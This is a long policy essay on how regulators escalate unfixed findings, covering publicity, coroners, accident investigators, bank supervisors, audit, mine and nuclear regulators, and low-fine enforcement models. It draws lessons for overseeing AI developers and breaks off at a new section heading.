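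Inspecting more often is no substitute for acting on the results. For *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat to double the inspection rate for a randomly chosen group of plants. The regulator could not target the extra visits, and the plants that received them complied only slightly more than the others.

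Duflo and colleagues attribute this to poor targeting. The random visits found fewer extreme polluters than the visits that the regulator chose for itself. It had been inspecting half the plants less than once a year, while those it expected to be dirtiest might get ten visits. In the researchers' simulations, inspections that the regulator assigned cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. It made these choices with poor information, and they estimate that better monitoring would reduce emissions further. (Another experiment in Gujarat made private auditors more accurate by changing how they were paid.)

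The targeting problem is smaller with AI developers because there are few companies to visit. An auditor still has to choose which parts of a large company to examine, and the unfixed findings from the last audit are an obvious place to start.

### Can publicity replace a penalty?

For most AI evaluators, the evidence on publicity matters more than the evidence on fines. In 2009, OSHA's national office told its regions to issue a press release whenever an inspection led to penalties above a cutoff of $40,000 in most regions and $45,000 in the rest. OSHA sent the releases to local newspapers and trade publications. *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2020) used the cutoff to measure the publicity's effect.

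A workplace with a $39,000 penalty had probably behaved much like one with a $41,000 penalty, but OSHA was far more likely to issue a press release about the second. Employers did not know about the cutoff for press releases, because OSHA had announced it only to its own staff. Johnson could therefore compare what happened near workplaces just below the cutoff with what happened near those just above it.

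An earlier draft of the paper, Johnson (2017), reported that a press release led to 1.7 fewer violations, a drop of 73 percent, in later inspections of other workplaces in the same sector within five kilometres. The published version estimates that OSHA would have needed 210 additional inspections to achieve the same effect. Duke's Sanford School of Public Policy, where Johnson taught, reports that the effect weakened with distance but persisted up to 50 kilometres away. It also reports that a former head of OSHA had heard from company lawyers that their clients feared a press release more than a fine.

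Johnson measured what publicity added to a penalty. OSHA had fined the workplaces on both sides of the cutoff, and its press releases announced the fines. Because his study has no group of employers whose faults OSHA published without punishing them, it can't show that publicity can replace enforcement, though its results are sometimes cited as proof of that. Some managers who read the news may have learned only that OSHA was active nearby, much as Shimshack and Ward's paper mills learned from a neighbour's fine.

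Johnson's explanation is that employers wanted to avoid trouble with their workers. After a press release about a neighbour, workplaces made substantial improvements where unions were strong but none where they were weak, as the American Economic Association's *Regulation by shaming* (2020) notes. Customers can also apply pressure. Starbucks stopped buying from a flavouring manufacturer a week after OSHA publicised violations there. A published finding seems to work when it reaches people who can penalise the company for ignoring it.

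### Bodies that have no power to punish

#### Coroners in England and Wales

A coroner who finds a risk of future deaths during an investigation must send a report to whoever has the power to reduce that risk. The recipient must reply in writing within 56 days, according to the Chief Coroner's *Reports to Prevent Future Deaths (PFD reports)*. In the reply, it must describe what it has done or will do, or explain why it proposes to do nothing. But the law sets no penalty for failing to reply, and the coroner has no power to pursue the matter after sending the report.

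Most recipients now reply. Coroners issued 713 prevention of future death reports in 2024, and 16 of them (just over 2 percent) still had a response outstanding when the Chief Coroner published her annual report, according to Clyde & Co's *Prevention of Future Death reports* (2026).

Other counts are much worse. In *Prevention without power*, the law firm TLT cites an independent tracker that showed 25.2 percent of responses overdue in July 2025. The tracker counts individual responses, and one report can require several, so the two figures are not directly comparable. Reports on some subjects have also often received no response. Coroners issued 29 reports about maternal deaths between 2013 and 2023, according to Briefly's *Coroners' advice on maternal deaths in England and Wales routinely ignored*. The law firm Hill Dickinson notes in *The limits of PFD Reports* that 62 percent of them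 received no response.

At the end of 2024, the Chief Coroner began publishing the names of organisations that had not replied to coroners' reports on preventing future deaths. The first list in *Non-responses to Prevention of Future Death (PFD) reports* (2026) contains 25 reports with replies due in 2024, up to 13 December. The three later lists each cover about six months and contain 12, 9 and 3 reports. The Ministry of Justice and its prison service accounted for 10 of the first 25 and do not appear in any later list.

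This is encouraging, but there was no comparison group, and the ministry may have reorganised its correspondence for other reasons. Publicity did not work on everyone. The College of Policing and the Royal College of Psychiatrists each appear in three of the four lists, although some of the listed reports went to several bodies and the lists do not show which ones failed to reply.

The lists also show only whether a reply arrived. TLT cites a review of responses about deaths in custody, which found that very few gave a timetable for action. If an organisation writes that it has already fixed the problem, the coroner cannot test the claim. A coroner who receives an inadequate reply can at most forward it to someone who may find it useful, such as the organisation's regulator. Clyde & Co report that the Chief Coroner defends this limit by saying that coroners are judges, not regulators.

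#### Accident investigators and government auditors

The US National Transportation Safety Board investigates transport accidents but cannot make rules for airlines. It sends recommendations to bodies that can, such as the Federal Aviation Administration. The Secretary of Transportation must answer the board's recommendations in writing within 90 days, and the board publishes its assessment of each response. By its own count, recipients have adopted roughly four in five of its recommendations.

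The remaining fifth can include very important recommendations. On 29 January 2025, a passenger jet and an army helicopter collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people on board. Since 2008 the board had been urging the FAA to require equipment that shows pilots the positions of nearby aircraft, and the FAA had not done so. The FAA also had records of more than 15,000 close encounters between helicopters and commercial planes near the airport since October 2021. In March 2025 the board urgently recommended closing part of a helicopter route there while certain runways were in use, and the FAA agreed within days, though the board's legal powers had not changed since January.

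The Government Accountability Office has a similar record. By its own count, federal agencies in most recent years had implemented roughly three-quarters of its recommendations within four years. The office publishes a list of open recommendations and reports to Congress, which controls the agencies' budgets.

High adoption rates like these can overstate an adviser's influence. An adviser who wants a good record can recommend changes the recipient was already willing to make, and a simple percentage gives a change to a form the same weight as new equipment for thousands of aircraft. The refused recommendations are likely to be the expensive ones. A body that advises AI developers should therefore publish how long its most serious findings have stayed open, as well as the share that developers have accepted.

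### Would the same things work on AI developers?

The advisers with good records had more than persuasion to rely on. The organizations they advised either had to respond or had their unfinished work tracked publicly, and another body usually had power over those organizations. The safety board advises an agency that can bind airlines, and the Government Accountability Office reports to the legislature that funds the agencies it audits. A bank supervisor's private warning has similar backing, because the supervisor can follow it with a formal order. Because these features occurred together, the evidence does not show how much each contributed.

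A duty to reply would probably carry over best to AI developers. A company with thousands of staff can easily answer a letter within 56 days, and the coroners' experience suggests that nearly all recipients will answer if those who don't are named on a short public list. This would not by itself close the gap that the Belfer Center found, because a company can reply without fixing the problem. An AI auditor would also need the right to test the fix.

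The effect of publicity is harder to predict. OSHA's press releases were news in places where a poultry plant rarely made the papers, whereas the largest AI companies are in the news every day. Hill Dickinson suggests that as coroners issue more reports, each may get less attention from executives and the media. But Johnson's results depended on workers who could put pressure on their employer. AI researchers are scarce and can easily find other jobs, which could give them the leverage that unions provided in his study, though nobody has measured whether a published safety finding makes them use it.

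The workplace evidence is mixed on whether large companies respond to enforcement. Haviland and colleagues found no effect of penalties at firms with more than 250 employees, and frontier developers are much larger than that. ISHN reports, however, that the California benefits appeared among both small and large employers. *When and Why Do Plants Comply?* (Gray and Shadbegian, 2005) found that in the 1980s, paper mills owned by larger firms responded less to inspections and more to other enforcement actions. If AI developers respond the same way, more visits from evaluators will achieve less than giving someone the power to act on what evaluators have already found.

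Large companies can also correct a fault in one place and leave it in another. Schubert and colleagues describe a US study in which companies that had broken the rules in one state later committed fewer violations there but more in other states. Another study found that inspecting one of a company's sites did not necessarily make its other sites safer. Similarly, an AI developer could have a working safeguard on its public chatbot but not on an internal platform, so an auditor should check a correction everywhere the same fault could occur.

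Shimshack and Ward's result may be the most useful for a small industry, where every company would hear about a fine on any of the others. But each paper mill had a numerical limit on its discharges, so it could tell what counted as a violation. A developer that reads about a rival's penalty for an inadequate risk report may not know whether its own report is adequate. Other companies would learn little from the penalty unless the regulator published the standard and explained how it applied it.

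It would also be harder to tell whether any of this had worked. Shimshack and Ward had tens of thousands of monthly readings, and Levine and his colleagues could count injuries. The catastrophes that AI safety frameworks are meant to prevent have no comparable yearly count, and a year without one is weak evidence that the risk has fallen. A regulator of AI developers would have to rely on a more modest measure, such as how many serious findings remain unfixed a year later when an independent tester checks the same control.

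## Should escalation be automatic or left to the regulator's judgement?

A regulator can know that a serious finding has been open for a year and still do nothing. Legislators can prevent this by making the next step compulsory once a case meets a set condition, or they can trust officials to weigh each case. A compromise is a presumption, under which officials escalate unless they can give a reason not to. US regulators of banks, audit firms, mines and nuclear plants have tried versions of all three.

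### Banks

The Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) divide federal supervision of state-chartered banks, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises national banks. When examiners find a weakness, they often start with a matter requiring attention, a written finding that they expect the bank to address in the normal course of business. The Fed's next step is a matter requiring immediate attention, which is for serious concerns that the bank's directors should deal with at once. The FDIC has its own names for these steps.

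If the bank does not respond in time, the agency can take informal enforcement action, typically a memorandum of understanding in which the bank commits to specific corrections. These agreements are usually private. Formal action is more severe and generally public, and includes written agreements, cease-and-desist orders and fines. Examiners also rate each bank from 1 (best) to 5 on its capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk, and give it an overall rating. Under the Fed's manual, an overall 3 generally leads to informal action and a 4 or 5 to formal action.

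#### Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank

From 2019 to 2021, Silicon Valley Bank's assets roughly tripled and Signature Bank's more than doubled, while the median for 19 similar banks grew by a third. Both relied heavily on deposits above the insurance limit, which customers tend to withdraw at the first sign of trouble. They failed within two days of each other in March 2023, costing the deposit insurance fund an estimated $22.5 billion. The Government Accountability Office's *Bank Supervision* (2024) traces what supervisors had told the two banks over the previous five years.

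In 2018 the Fed issued Silicon Valley Bank ten findings known as "matters requiring attention", two of which concerned risk management or liquidity (a bank's ability to meet withdrawals). By the time the bank failed, the Fed had issued 68 findings since 2018, 14 of which called for immediate attention. In 2021 examiners found "foundational shortcomings" in the bank's liquidity stress tests and its planning for a cash emergency. In July 2022 the Fed started an informal enforcement action, which would take the form of a memorandum. According to American Banker, staff began working on the memorandum with the Fed's legal division in late August, then kept it open so that examiners could do more work. They had not finished it when the bank failed.

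The FDIC's 2018 recommendations about Signature Bank's liquidity stress tests and emergency funding plan were still open when the bank failed. In 2019 the FDIC downgraded Signature's liquidity rating from 2 to 3 and issued 18 recommendations on liquidity. But its manual tied enforcement mainly to a bank's overall rating, and a poor rating on one component did not trigger enforcement. The FDIC took enforcement action only on the day before the bank closed.

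GAO found that examiners had generally explained the problems clearly to both banks. But the examiners had no set point at which they had to act. The Fed's guidance listed ten factors for them to consider, including how many findings were open and how material they were, but it did not specify a number or define "material". Fed officials said that Silicon Valley Bank had three times as many findings as the average bank in its supervisory group, but no rule attached a consequence to that.

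The Fed argued that specific criteria would limit examiners' discretion and leave them little room to respond to new risks. In response, GAO cited a report from the Bank for International Settlements, which argued that rules can set a minimum standard while supervisors keep their discretion to go further. A rule that requires action after a year, for example, would still let supervisors act after a month.

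The FDIC had moved partway towards such a rule in August 2023. It told examiners to consider enforcement if a bank had not corrected a serious matter by the end of an examination cycle, or if the matter had come back. An examiner who decided against enforcement had to justify that in writing to regional managers. GAO noted that the 2023 instruction would have forced examiners to consider escalating Signature's liquidity problems as early as 2019, but they could still have decided not to. FDIC officials said they planned to require escalation.

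Banks were already subject to one automatic trigger, but it did not take effect before Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank failed in 2023. The procedure, called prompt corrective action, sorts banks into five categories by their capital, the cushion that absorbs losses, and requires regulators to take harsher measures as capital shrinks. At the end of 2022, the main capital ratio of Silicon Valley Bank's parent company was 12 percent, higher than the average for banks of similar size, and Signature's was 10 percent. Capital tends to fall only after bad decisions have turned into losses. GAO recommended in 2011 that regulators consider triggers tied directly to unsafe practices. In 2024 it asked Congress to consider requiring such triggers, and suggested interest-rate risk, concentrated assets and poor management as possible indicators.

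Little of this had happened by 2026. GAO reports that Congress had taken no action as of February, and in August the Fed said it was still evaluating its escalation procedures. GAO's second *Bank Supervision* report (November 2024) noted that the Fed had never finalised an early-intervention rule that Congress required in 2010. The FDIC did build a system for tracking its recommendations, and GAO accepted it as complete in 2025.

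GAO makes a strong case that clearer triggers would have brought earlier action, but nobody can know whether earlier action would have saved either bank. A trigger based only on the age of a finding would also have been indiscriminate. At the end of 2019, Silicon Valley Bank had 17 open findings, and only three concerned liquidity or risk management. If all 17 had become orders, the bank's managers would have had to divide their attention between those three and 14 other legal deadlines.

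#### The 2026 rule

The OCC, which supervised neither bank, had a firmer policy than the other two agencies. Its *Bank Enforcement Actions and Related Matters* (2023) set a presumption in favour of formal action when a bank's board had failed to correct earlier findings, whatever the bank's rating or financial condition. The OCC's stated aim was simply to get corrections made well before a weakness damaged the bank, although there is also a formal economic case for treating repeat offenders more harshly.

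An appendix dealt with "persistent weaknesses", mainly at large or complex banks. These included a poor overall or management rating for more than three years, and missed deadlines for corrections required by a formal action. The OCC would then presume that increasingly severe measures were warranted, such as limits on growth (the Fed had capped Wells Fargo's assets in 2018). If those failed, it could require the bank to sell businesses or leave markets. The OCC could still decide against escalating, because it promised to use judgement based on all the circumstances.

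On 27 August 2026 the OCC deleted that appendix (OCC, 2026). The same day, it and the FDIC issued a joint rule, *Unsafe or Unsound Practices, Matters Requiring Attention* (OCC and FDIC, 2026). An "unsafe or unsound practice" is one of the main legal grounds for an order against a bank. Under the rule, a practice qualifies only if it departs from generally accepted standards of prudent operation. It must also have materially harmed the bank's financial condition or, if continued, be likely to do so or to present a material risk of loss to the insurance fund.

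The agencies state in their explanation that "mere failure to remediate" a matter requiring attention is not an unsafe or unsound practice. Banks must still take corrective action, but the regulator cannot issue an order on this ground solely because a bank has failed to do so.

*Bank Enforcement Actions and Related Matters* (2026) sets out the OCC's new escalation steps. If a bank fails to correct a finding about material financial risk in time, a memorandum of understanding "may be appropriate". If the bank then breaks the memorandum, the OCC may take formal action, generally a cease-and-desist order. But breaking the memorandum is not a legal ground for that order, so the OCC would normally have to show an unsafe practice or a substantive violation of law. Repetition matters more when a bank breaks a law, because a pattern of violations is one of the things that makes a violation substantive.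 The OCC also has a separate procedure for breaches of its safety guidelines, and it reserves the right to take any lawful action at any time.

Supervisory observations sit below the escalation ladder, and a bank may ignore them. Under OCC's *Matters Requiring Attention* (2026), examiners must record the observations they send but may not track the bank's response. They also may not escalate an observation to a matter requiring attention solely because the bank didn't act on it.

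The Fed was not part of the joint rule but has moved in the same direction. *Updated Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles* (Guynn and Williams, 2026), a memo to Fed supervisory staff, allows a matter requiring attention on safety grounds only when there is a significant probability of significant harm or such harm has already happened. An enforcement action for an unsafe practice requires an "abnormal probability of abnormal harm", or abnormal harm that has already happened. If a bank finds a weakness itself and promptly starts a reasonable correction, examiners will presumptively record the weakness as an observation.

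#### Were the regulators right about process findings?

The regulators' main reason for the change is that findings about paperwork had crowded out findings about money. Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, has cited matters requiring attention about documentation gaps and committee attendance, according to JD Supra's *Regulatory Realignment* (2026). Bankers who supported the joint rule told the OCC and FDIC that staff were spending more and more time on examiners' demands. One argued that the findings had become a way to make policy privately, bank by bank, without public rulemaking.

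They also draw the opposite lesson from Silicon Valley Bank. Hill (2025), then the FDIC's acting chairman, argues in *Proposal Regarding Unsafe or Unsound Practices, Matters Requiring Attention* that most of the criticisms open when the bank failed had nothing to do with core financial risks. The one criticism about interest rates, Hill adds, concerned the bank's modelling and not the hole in its balance sheet. GAO's figures give this some support, since only 15 of the 68 findings issued since 2018 (about 22 percent) concerned liquidity or risk management.

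But supervisors did make those 15 findings, in the areas that GAO says contributed to the failure, and five of them called for immediate attention. Fewer trivial findings might have made the important ones stand out, but supervisors would still have had to decide when to stop writing findings and issue an order. An outside review of the failure points to another cause of delay. Hogan Lovells Cadwalader's *FRB Vice Chair For Supervision Bowman Announces Five-Region Supervisory Structure* (2026) reports that Bowman cited that review when she said that a proliferation of committees had slowed decisions and made it unclear who was accountable.

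Opponents of the joint rule objected that it is often too late to prevent material harm once it is likely, and that a likelihood test overlooks improbable disasters. They also argued that weak policies and procedures can be an early sign of financial trouble, but the agencies said this did not match their experience. According to Mondaq's *Final OCC/FDIC Rule Provides Greater Transparency And Consistency*, the rule's definition of financial harm covers every component of a bank's rating except management. GAO, by contrast, had proposed poor management as a possible trigger.

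The agencies' best reply is that a matter requiring attention needs only a reasonable expectation of harm under foreseeable conditions. They say that examiners could have foreseen sharply higher interest rates throughout 2022 and written up a bank's exposure to them. Their examples of what could endanger the insurance fund also include poor emergency funding arrangements, which is close to what the FDIC found at Signature in 2018. The new standards would therefore probably have allowed examiners to make many of the findings that mattered, but would not have required anyone to escalate them.

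It is too early to see results. Arnold & Porter's *OCC and FDIC Overhaul Bank Supervision, MRAs, and Enforcement Framework* (2026) predicts significantly fewer new matters requiring attention. A fall would not show that banks had become safer, since examiners would be applying a narrower definition. Bloomberg Law's *FDIC Tells Staff to Narrow Bank Examinations Ahead of Final Rule* (2026) reports that the FDIC had already told examiners in December 2025 to restructure or close some open findings.

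The complaint about process is a fair warning to anyone writing rules for AI developers. Many outside findings about these developers, such as METR's objections to Anthropic's staff survey, concern process, and a regulator that escalated every one would soon be in disputes over details like questionnaires. The banks' solution would be hard to copy, though, because a bank examiner can estimate a loss from past losses, and nobody has a comparable record of catastrophes caused by AI. If a regulator had to show that severe harm was likely before issuing an order, it could almost never issue one.

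### Audit firms

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created in 2002 after the Enron scandal, inspects the firms that audit companies listed in the United States. The public part of each inspection report describes faults in particular audits without naming the clients. Another part, which the board initially keeps private, criticises the firm's own system of quality control. By law, the firm has 12 months from the date of the report to deal with those criticisms to the board's satisfaction. The board publishes them if the firm fails to do so, and otherwise keeps them secret permanently.

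The only penalty is publicity, but failure to remediate is enough to trigger it. The board does not have to prove that the weak controls caused a bad audit or cost an investor money. The firm also has a strong reason to act during the year, because it can still prevent its clients from seeing the criticism.

The best-known early use was against Deloitte. The board's report on its 2007 inspection of the firm was dated May 2008, so Deloitte had until May 2009 to address the board's criticisms. The board published them in October 2011, about 29 months after the deadline. Officials first had to judge whether the firm's changes were good enough, and a firm can ask the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to review that judgement. So an automatic consequence can still arrive late if someone has to decide whether the company has met the condition.

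Some firms were criticised again the following year. In 2013, for example, the board published criticisms of PwC from its 2008 and 2009 inspections. Publication is the only automatic penalty, so a second failure only leads to more of it. The board can fine a firm or bar it from auditing listed companies, but only through a separate disciplinary case. Faults in individual audits can also accumulate without triggering the 12-month deadline. Inspectors found serious deficiencies in about two-thirds of the BDO audits they reviewed in 2022 and in 86 percent of those they reviewed in 2023.

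Better results are also hard to interpret. Across the Big Four's US firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC), the share of inspected audits with serious deficiencies fell from 26 percent in 2023 to 20 percent in 2024. The firms may have improved, or the inspectors may have been more lenient. Inspectors also choose a different set of audits each year, many because they look risky, so the rate can fall because the set was easier. An escalation rule based on such a rate would need a stable sample and a consistent way of grading faults.

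Between 2015 and 2017, some senior staff at KPMG tried to improve the firm's inspection results by obtaining confidential lists of the audits that the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board planned to inspect. Current and former board employees helped them. The KPMG staff then reviewed and revised the paperwork for those audits before the inspectors arrived. In 2019, KPMG paid the SEC a $50 million penalty for this and for cheating by its auditors on internal training exams. An AI developer that learned which control an auditor planned to test could similarly revise its logs before the test.

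### Mines

Congress wrote an even stronger trigger for mines in 1977, the year after two explosions at the Scotia coal mine in Kentucky killed 26 people. It covers violations that could contribute significantly and substantially to a safety hazard, which usually means a serious injury is reasonably likely. The Mine Safety and Health Administration must notify any operator whose mine has a pattern of such violations. If inspectors find another within 90 days of the notice, they must order miners out of the affected area until the operator fixes it. Each further violation of this kind brings another withdrawal order, until an inspection of the whole mine finds none.

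The rule is severe because an idle section of a mine earns nothing, and nobody has to calculate a fine. But Congress had left it to the agency to define a "pattern", and without a definition the compulsory steps never began.

The agency didn't issue regulations until 1990, and they made the power harder to use. The agency would first warn an operator of a potential pattern of violations and give it a chance to improve. It would also count only violations that had become final, so an operator could keep a citation out of the count while an appeal was pending. After Congress raised the penalties in 2006, operators contested many more citations, and by early 2010 the review commission had a backlog of more than 16,000 cases. In September 2010 the Labor Department's inspector general reported that the agency had never successfully used the power in 32 years. For a time, officials had limited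 how many mines each district could put forward because they lacked the staff to follow them up.

#### Upper Big Branch

On 5 April 2010, an explosion at the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. The federal mine safety agency had warned the mine of a potential pattern of violations in December 2007, and the operator, a subsidiary of Massey Energy, then reduced its rate of serious violations enough to avoid a formal notice. The improvement did not last, and in 2009 inspectors issued more than 500 citations and orders there, including 48 that ordered miners out of part of the mine under a different section of the law.

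The mine should have received a second warning in late 2009, but a programming error left some of its violations out of the agency's count. Even without the error, the operator would first have received another letter and another chance to improve, so the error probably did not change what happened in April. The larger faults were in the system's design, which let the operator get off the list by improving temporarily and keep violations from counting by contesting them.

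The agency issued its first lasting pattern notices in April 2011, to two coal mines in Kentucky and West Virginia. It did so under the old regulations, which suggests that it had failed to issue any for three decades partly because it was unwilling, and not only because it lacked the means.

#### The 2013 reform

A new rule in 2013 abolished the preliminary warning and let the agency count citations as soon as inspectors issued them, even if they were under appeal. The agency also published its screening criteria so operators could check whether their mines met them. A mine can meet the criteria in either of two ways.

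A mine can be identified for review in two ways. The first requires at least 50 serious violations in 12 months, a high rate of violations or a high degree of negligence, frequent use of stronger orders by inspectors, and injuries worse than the average for similar mines. The second requires at least 100 serious violations and at least 40 of the stronger orders in the same period. Officials then consider any mitigating circumstances, such as an agreed programme of corrections that is already working. Withdrawal orders become automatic only after the agency has issued the mine a notice.

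Operators objected that they could lose production because of citations that a judge later threw out. That risk is real, but the agency accepted it because operators could otherwise delay enforcement by filing appeals. A regulator could reduce the unfairness by holding a fast hearing on the citations that put a company over the threshold, instead of waiting for every appeal to finish.

The violation counts used for coal mines would not carry over to AI. A large coal mine can collect 100 serious violations in a year because inspectors visit often and the safety standards are detailed. An AI developer might have only two or three serious findings, so a threshold of fifty would make no sense. With so few findings, a trigger has to depend on how severe each one is and how long it goes unfixed.

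### Nuclear plants

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has used that kind of trigger since 2000. It grades each inspection finding green, white, yellow or red, in order of increasing seriousness. For most faults that affect the reactor, the grade depends on how much the fault raised the estimated chance of core damage. An increase of less than one in a million per year is green, up to one in 100,000 is white, up to one in 10,000 is yellow, and anything higher is red. The NRC also grades statistics that the plants report, such as the number of unplanned shutdowns.

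The NRC enters these results in a five-column table called the action matrix. The version below is the one it was using in May 2025, when President Trump ordered it to revise its oversight process to reduce unnecessary burdens.

| Column | What puts a plant there | What the NRC does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | All results are green | Carries out routine inspections |
| 2 | One or two white results in a broad area such as reactor safety | Adds an inspection to check that the company has found and corrected the cause |
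| 3 | Three white results in one area, or one yellow | Inspects more deeply, including whether the same cause has affected other parts of the plant |
| 4 | One red result, several yellows, or poor results in one aspect of safety for more than four quarters in a row | Sends a large team to examine the whole plant and its management, and obtains formal commitments or issues an order |
| 5 | The NRC concludes that the company's overall performance is unacceptable | Keeps the plant shut by changing, suspending or revoking its licence |

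This is the most fully specified of the four systems. It defines persistence numerically, so a plant with only moderately bad results reaches column 4 if they continue for long enough. The NRC's staff can depart from the matrix, but only with the approval of the agency's most senior career official, who must tell the commissioners. This lets the regulator use its judgement but requires a record when it does. Column 5 depends almost wholly on judgement, which is sensible for a decision to close a power station.

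The NRC applied the matrix to a repeat finding at the Pilgrim plant in Massachusetts. A safety relief valve failed to open properly after a storm in February 2013, and the company, Entergy, did not identify and correct the cause. A second valve failed for a similar reason during another storm in January 2015. The NRC graded the failure to correct the first fault as white. That finding alone would have put a plant in column 2, but Pilgrim already had poor results, and in September 2015 the NRC moved it to column 4.

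Years of extra inspections followed. In October 2015 Entergy announced that it would close Pilgrim, blaming mainly low electricity prices and rising costs. The NRC returned the plant to column 1 in March 2019, and Entergy closed it permanently that May. The escalation got the faults corrected, but because Entergy already planned to close the plant, it is hard to say whether the result was worth the cost.

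Even a precise trigger does not work if nobody has found the fault. In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor vessel's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. The measures used in the matrix, like the banks' capital ratios, had not yet changed, so the plant's published results were still green.

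Companies also have a reason to try to influence the measurements. A nuclear plant's score drops from green to white if it has more than three unplanned shutdowns in about a year of operation, so early critics worried that operators might hesitate to shut down a reactor by hand when they should. The same incentive leads to long technical arguments over the boundary between green and white. An AI regulator would face worse arguments because it has no accepted way to calculate how much a missing safeguard raises the chance of a catastrophe. It would have to define its grades in words, for example by whether the fault disabled a protection that the developer's safety framework treats as essential.

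### What automatic triggers gain and how companies game them

The clearest benefit of an automatic trigger is that someone has to make a decision by a known date. At Silicon Valley Bank, the liquidity findings stayed open while staff did more work, and no official ever decided that they did not deserve an order. With a trigger, a named person has to defend a decision not to act, which helps even if that person is free to make it. A default with written exceptions, such as the NRC's, keeps most of that benefit without forcing the regulator to issue foolish orders.

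Triggers also help companies plan. Under the 2013 mining criteria, an operator can count its own violations and see how close it is to a notice. Similarly, a firm under a known enforcement pyramid can see what sanction its next refusal will bring. A vague list of factors makes it easier for a company to hope that it will be the exception.

If an uncorrected finding must automatically lead to an order, a manager who wants to avoid a dispute has more reason to leave the finding out or grade it less seriously at the start. Examiners of two banks told GAO they were concerned that FDIC managers had altered their conclusions without consulting them or had been unreceptive to other views. GAO recommended documented meetings before managers make substantive changes, with any disagreement recorded, and any regulator with an automatic trigger needs a similar safeguard.

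A company can also get round the rule by having a finding closed early. If the clock runs only while a finding is open, a quick correction can stop it even if the correction soon fails. The OCC's manual partly guards against this by labelling a finding as a repeat if the OCC closed the earlier one and a substantially similar fault returns within three years. It calls a fault that the bank never fixed "past due". But the Fed now tells examiners not to test whether a correction lasts before closing a finding. If the correction later fails, they are to issue a new finding or take more forceful action. That is reasonable if the examiners come back to check and the new finding includes the history of the old one. Otherwise a company could repeat the cycle of correction and relapse indefinitely, as Upper Big Branch did once.

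A company can also split one fault into several or rename it. Recording the underlying cause of each fault makes this harder, and the FDIC reminded its staff in 2023 to do so in every finding. But recording causes also makes the trigger less automatic, because people can disagree about whether two faults have the same cause.

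## Can escalation work when the fines are small?

The fines that US state laws set for frontier AI developers reach a few million dollars at most, which is trivial to the largest developers. A developer could pay the fine as a cost of doing business and leave the fault unfixed. Yet environmental regulators have long reported high compliance despite fines that look even weaker. *Implementing Environmental Regulation* (Heyes, 2000) reports that Connecticut had about 800 known violations of pollution rules in an average year, of which only 21 led to a penalty. Those penalties averaged $221, or less than $6 when spread across all known violations.

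Part of the explanation may be bad data, because agencies usually count a polluter as compliant until they can show otherwise. Heyes cites a 1979 estimate that only 3 percent of the sources officially in full compliance with air pollution limits actually were. But the economist Winston Harrington showed in *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted* (1988) that even a firm that cares only about money might comply much of the time when fines are low. In his model, this depends on how the regulator treats a firm after catching it.

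### Harrington's two groups

The regulator divides firms into an ordinary group, which it inspects rarely and punishes lightly, and a watched group, which it inspects often and fines as heavily as the law allows. An ordinary firm caught breaking the rule moves to the watched group. It can return only after an inspector finds it complying.

Suppose complying costs a firm 10 per period. In the watched group, the chance of inspection is 0.5 and the fine is 12, so a firm that violates expects to pay 0.5 × 12 = 6 per period. If the regulator always treated every firm this way, none would comply, because 6 is less than 10.

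Now add an ordinary group, in which the chance of inspection is 0.1 and there is no fine, and assume that one clean inspection is enough for release. A firm that never complies will eventually be caught, and from then on it pays an average of 6 per period for ever. A firm that complies only while watched does much better:

- It stays in the ordinary group for an average of 1 ÷ 0.1 = 10 periods before an inspector catches it.
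- It stays in the watched group for an average of 1 ÷ 0.5 = 2 periods before an inspector finds it complying.
- It is therefore watched for 2 periods in every 12, or one sixth of the time.
- It pays 10 in each of those 2 periods and nothing in the other 10, so its average cost is 20 ÷ 12 = 1.67 per period.

While the firm is being watched, it pays 10 to avoid an expected fine of 6, because passing an inspection also frees it from that scrutiny for about ten periods. Economists call this effect leverage.

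However, the firm breaks the rule five sixths of the time. The regulator can reduce this by inspecting the ordinary group more often. If the chance of inspection there rises to 0.5, the firm spends an average of 2 periods in each group. It complies half the time, at an average cost of 20 ÷ 4 = 5, which is still less than 6. At 0.75, it would comply three fifths of the time and pay exactly 6. Inspecting more often than that would backfire, because the firm would then save money by never complying.

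In the long run, a firm in this model will not spend more on compliance than the fines it would otherwise expect to pay. If a safeguard costs a developer $30 million a year and the most it can expect to pay in fines is $3 million a year, no schedule of inspections will make it use the safeguard more than a tenth of the time. *Targeting Enforcement to Improve Compliance with Environmental Regulations* (Friesen 2001) shows that dividing firms into groups has no advantage if the regulator wants full compliance, which requires the expected fine in the ordinary group to be at least as high as the cost of complying.

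One proposed remedy is a third group for firms caught violating while watched, which they can never leave. In *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement*, Cason and Gangadharan (2006) note that this can greatly reduce violations in theory. But if inspectors sometimes wrongly accuse firms that are complying, every firm eventually enters the third group. That would be a serious problem in AI auditing, which has no agreed standard yet.

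Cason and Gangadharan also tested the two-group system on 114 students, who chose whether to comply with a rule and earned money based on the results. In the version closest to the example above, complying cost 200 and the expected fine in the watched group was 150. The model predicts no compliance in the ordinary group and full compliance in the watched group, but the students complied 11 percent of the time in the ordinary group and 63 percent in the watched group. An earlier experiment by other researchers found 12 and 75 percent. Leverage raised compliance, but by less than the model predicts, and students earning about $13 may not behave like a company with lawyers to advise it.

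A rival explanation for compliance under weak fines, suggested by Heyes and Rickman (1999) in *Regulatory Dealing*, is that regulators overlook some violations in exchange for compliance elsewhere. Suppose a firm faces two rules that each cost 15 to obey, and the maximum fine for breaking either is 10. It will break both and pay 20 in fines. If the regulator offers to ignore one violation in return for compliance with the other rule, the firm will accept, because it then pays only 15. An AI regulator could similarly tolerate poor paperwork from a developer that fixes its security, though this bargain would be hard to defend in public.

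### Nursing homes that relapsed

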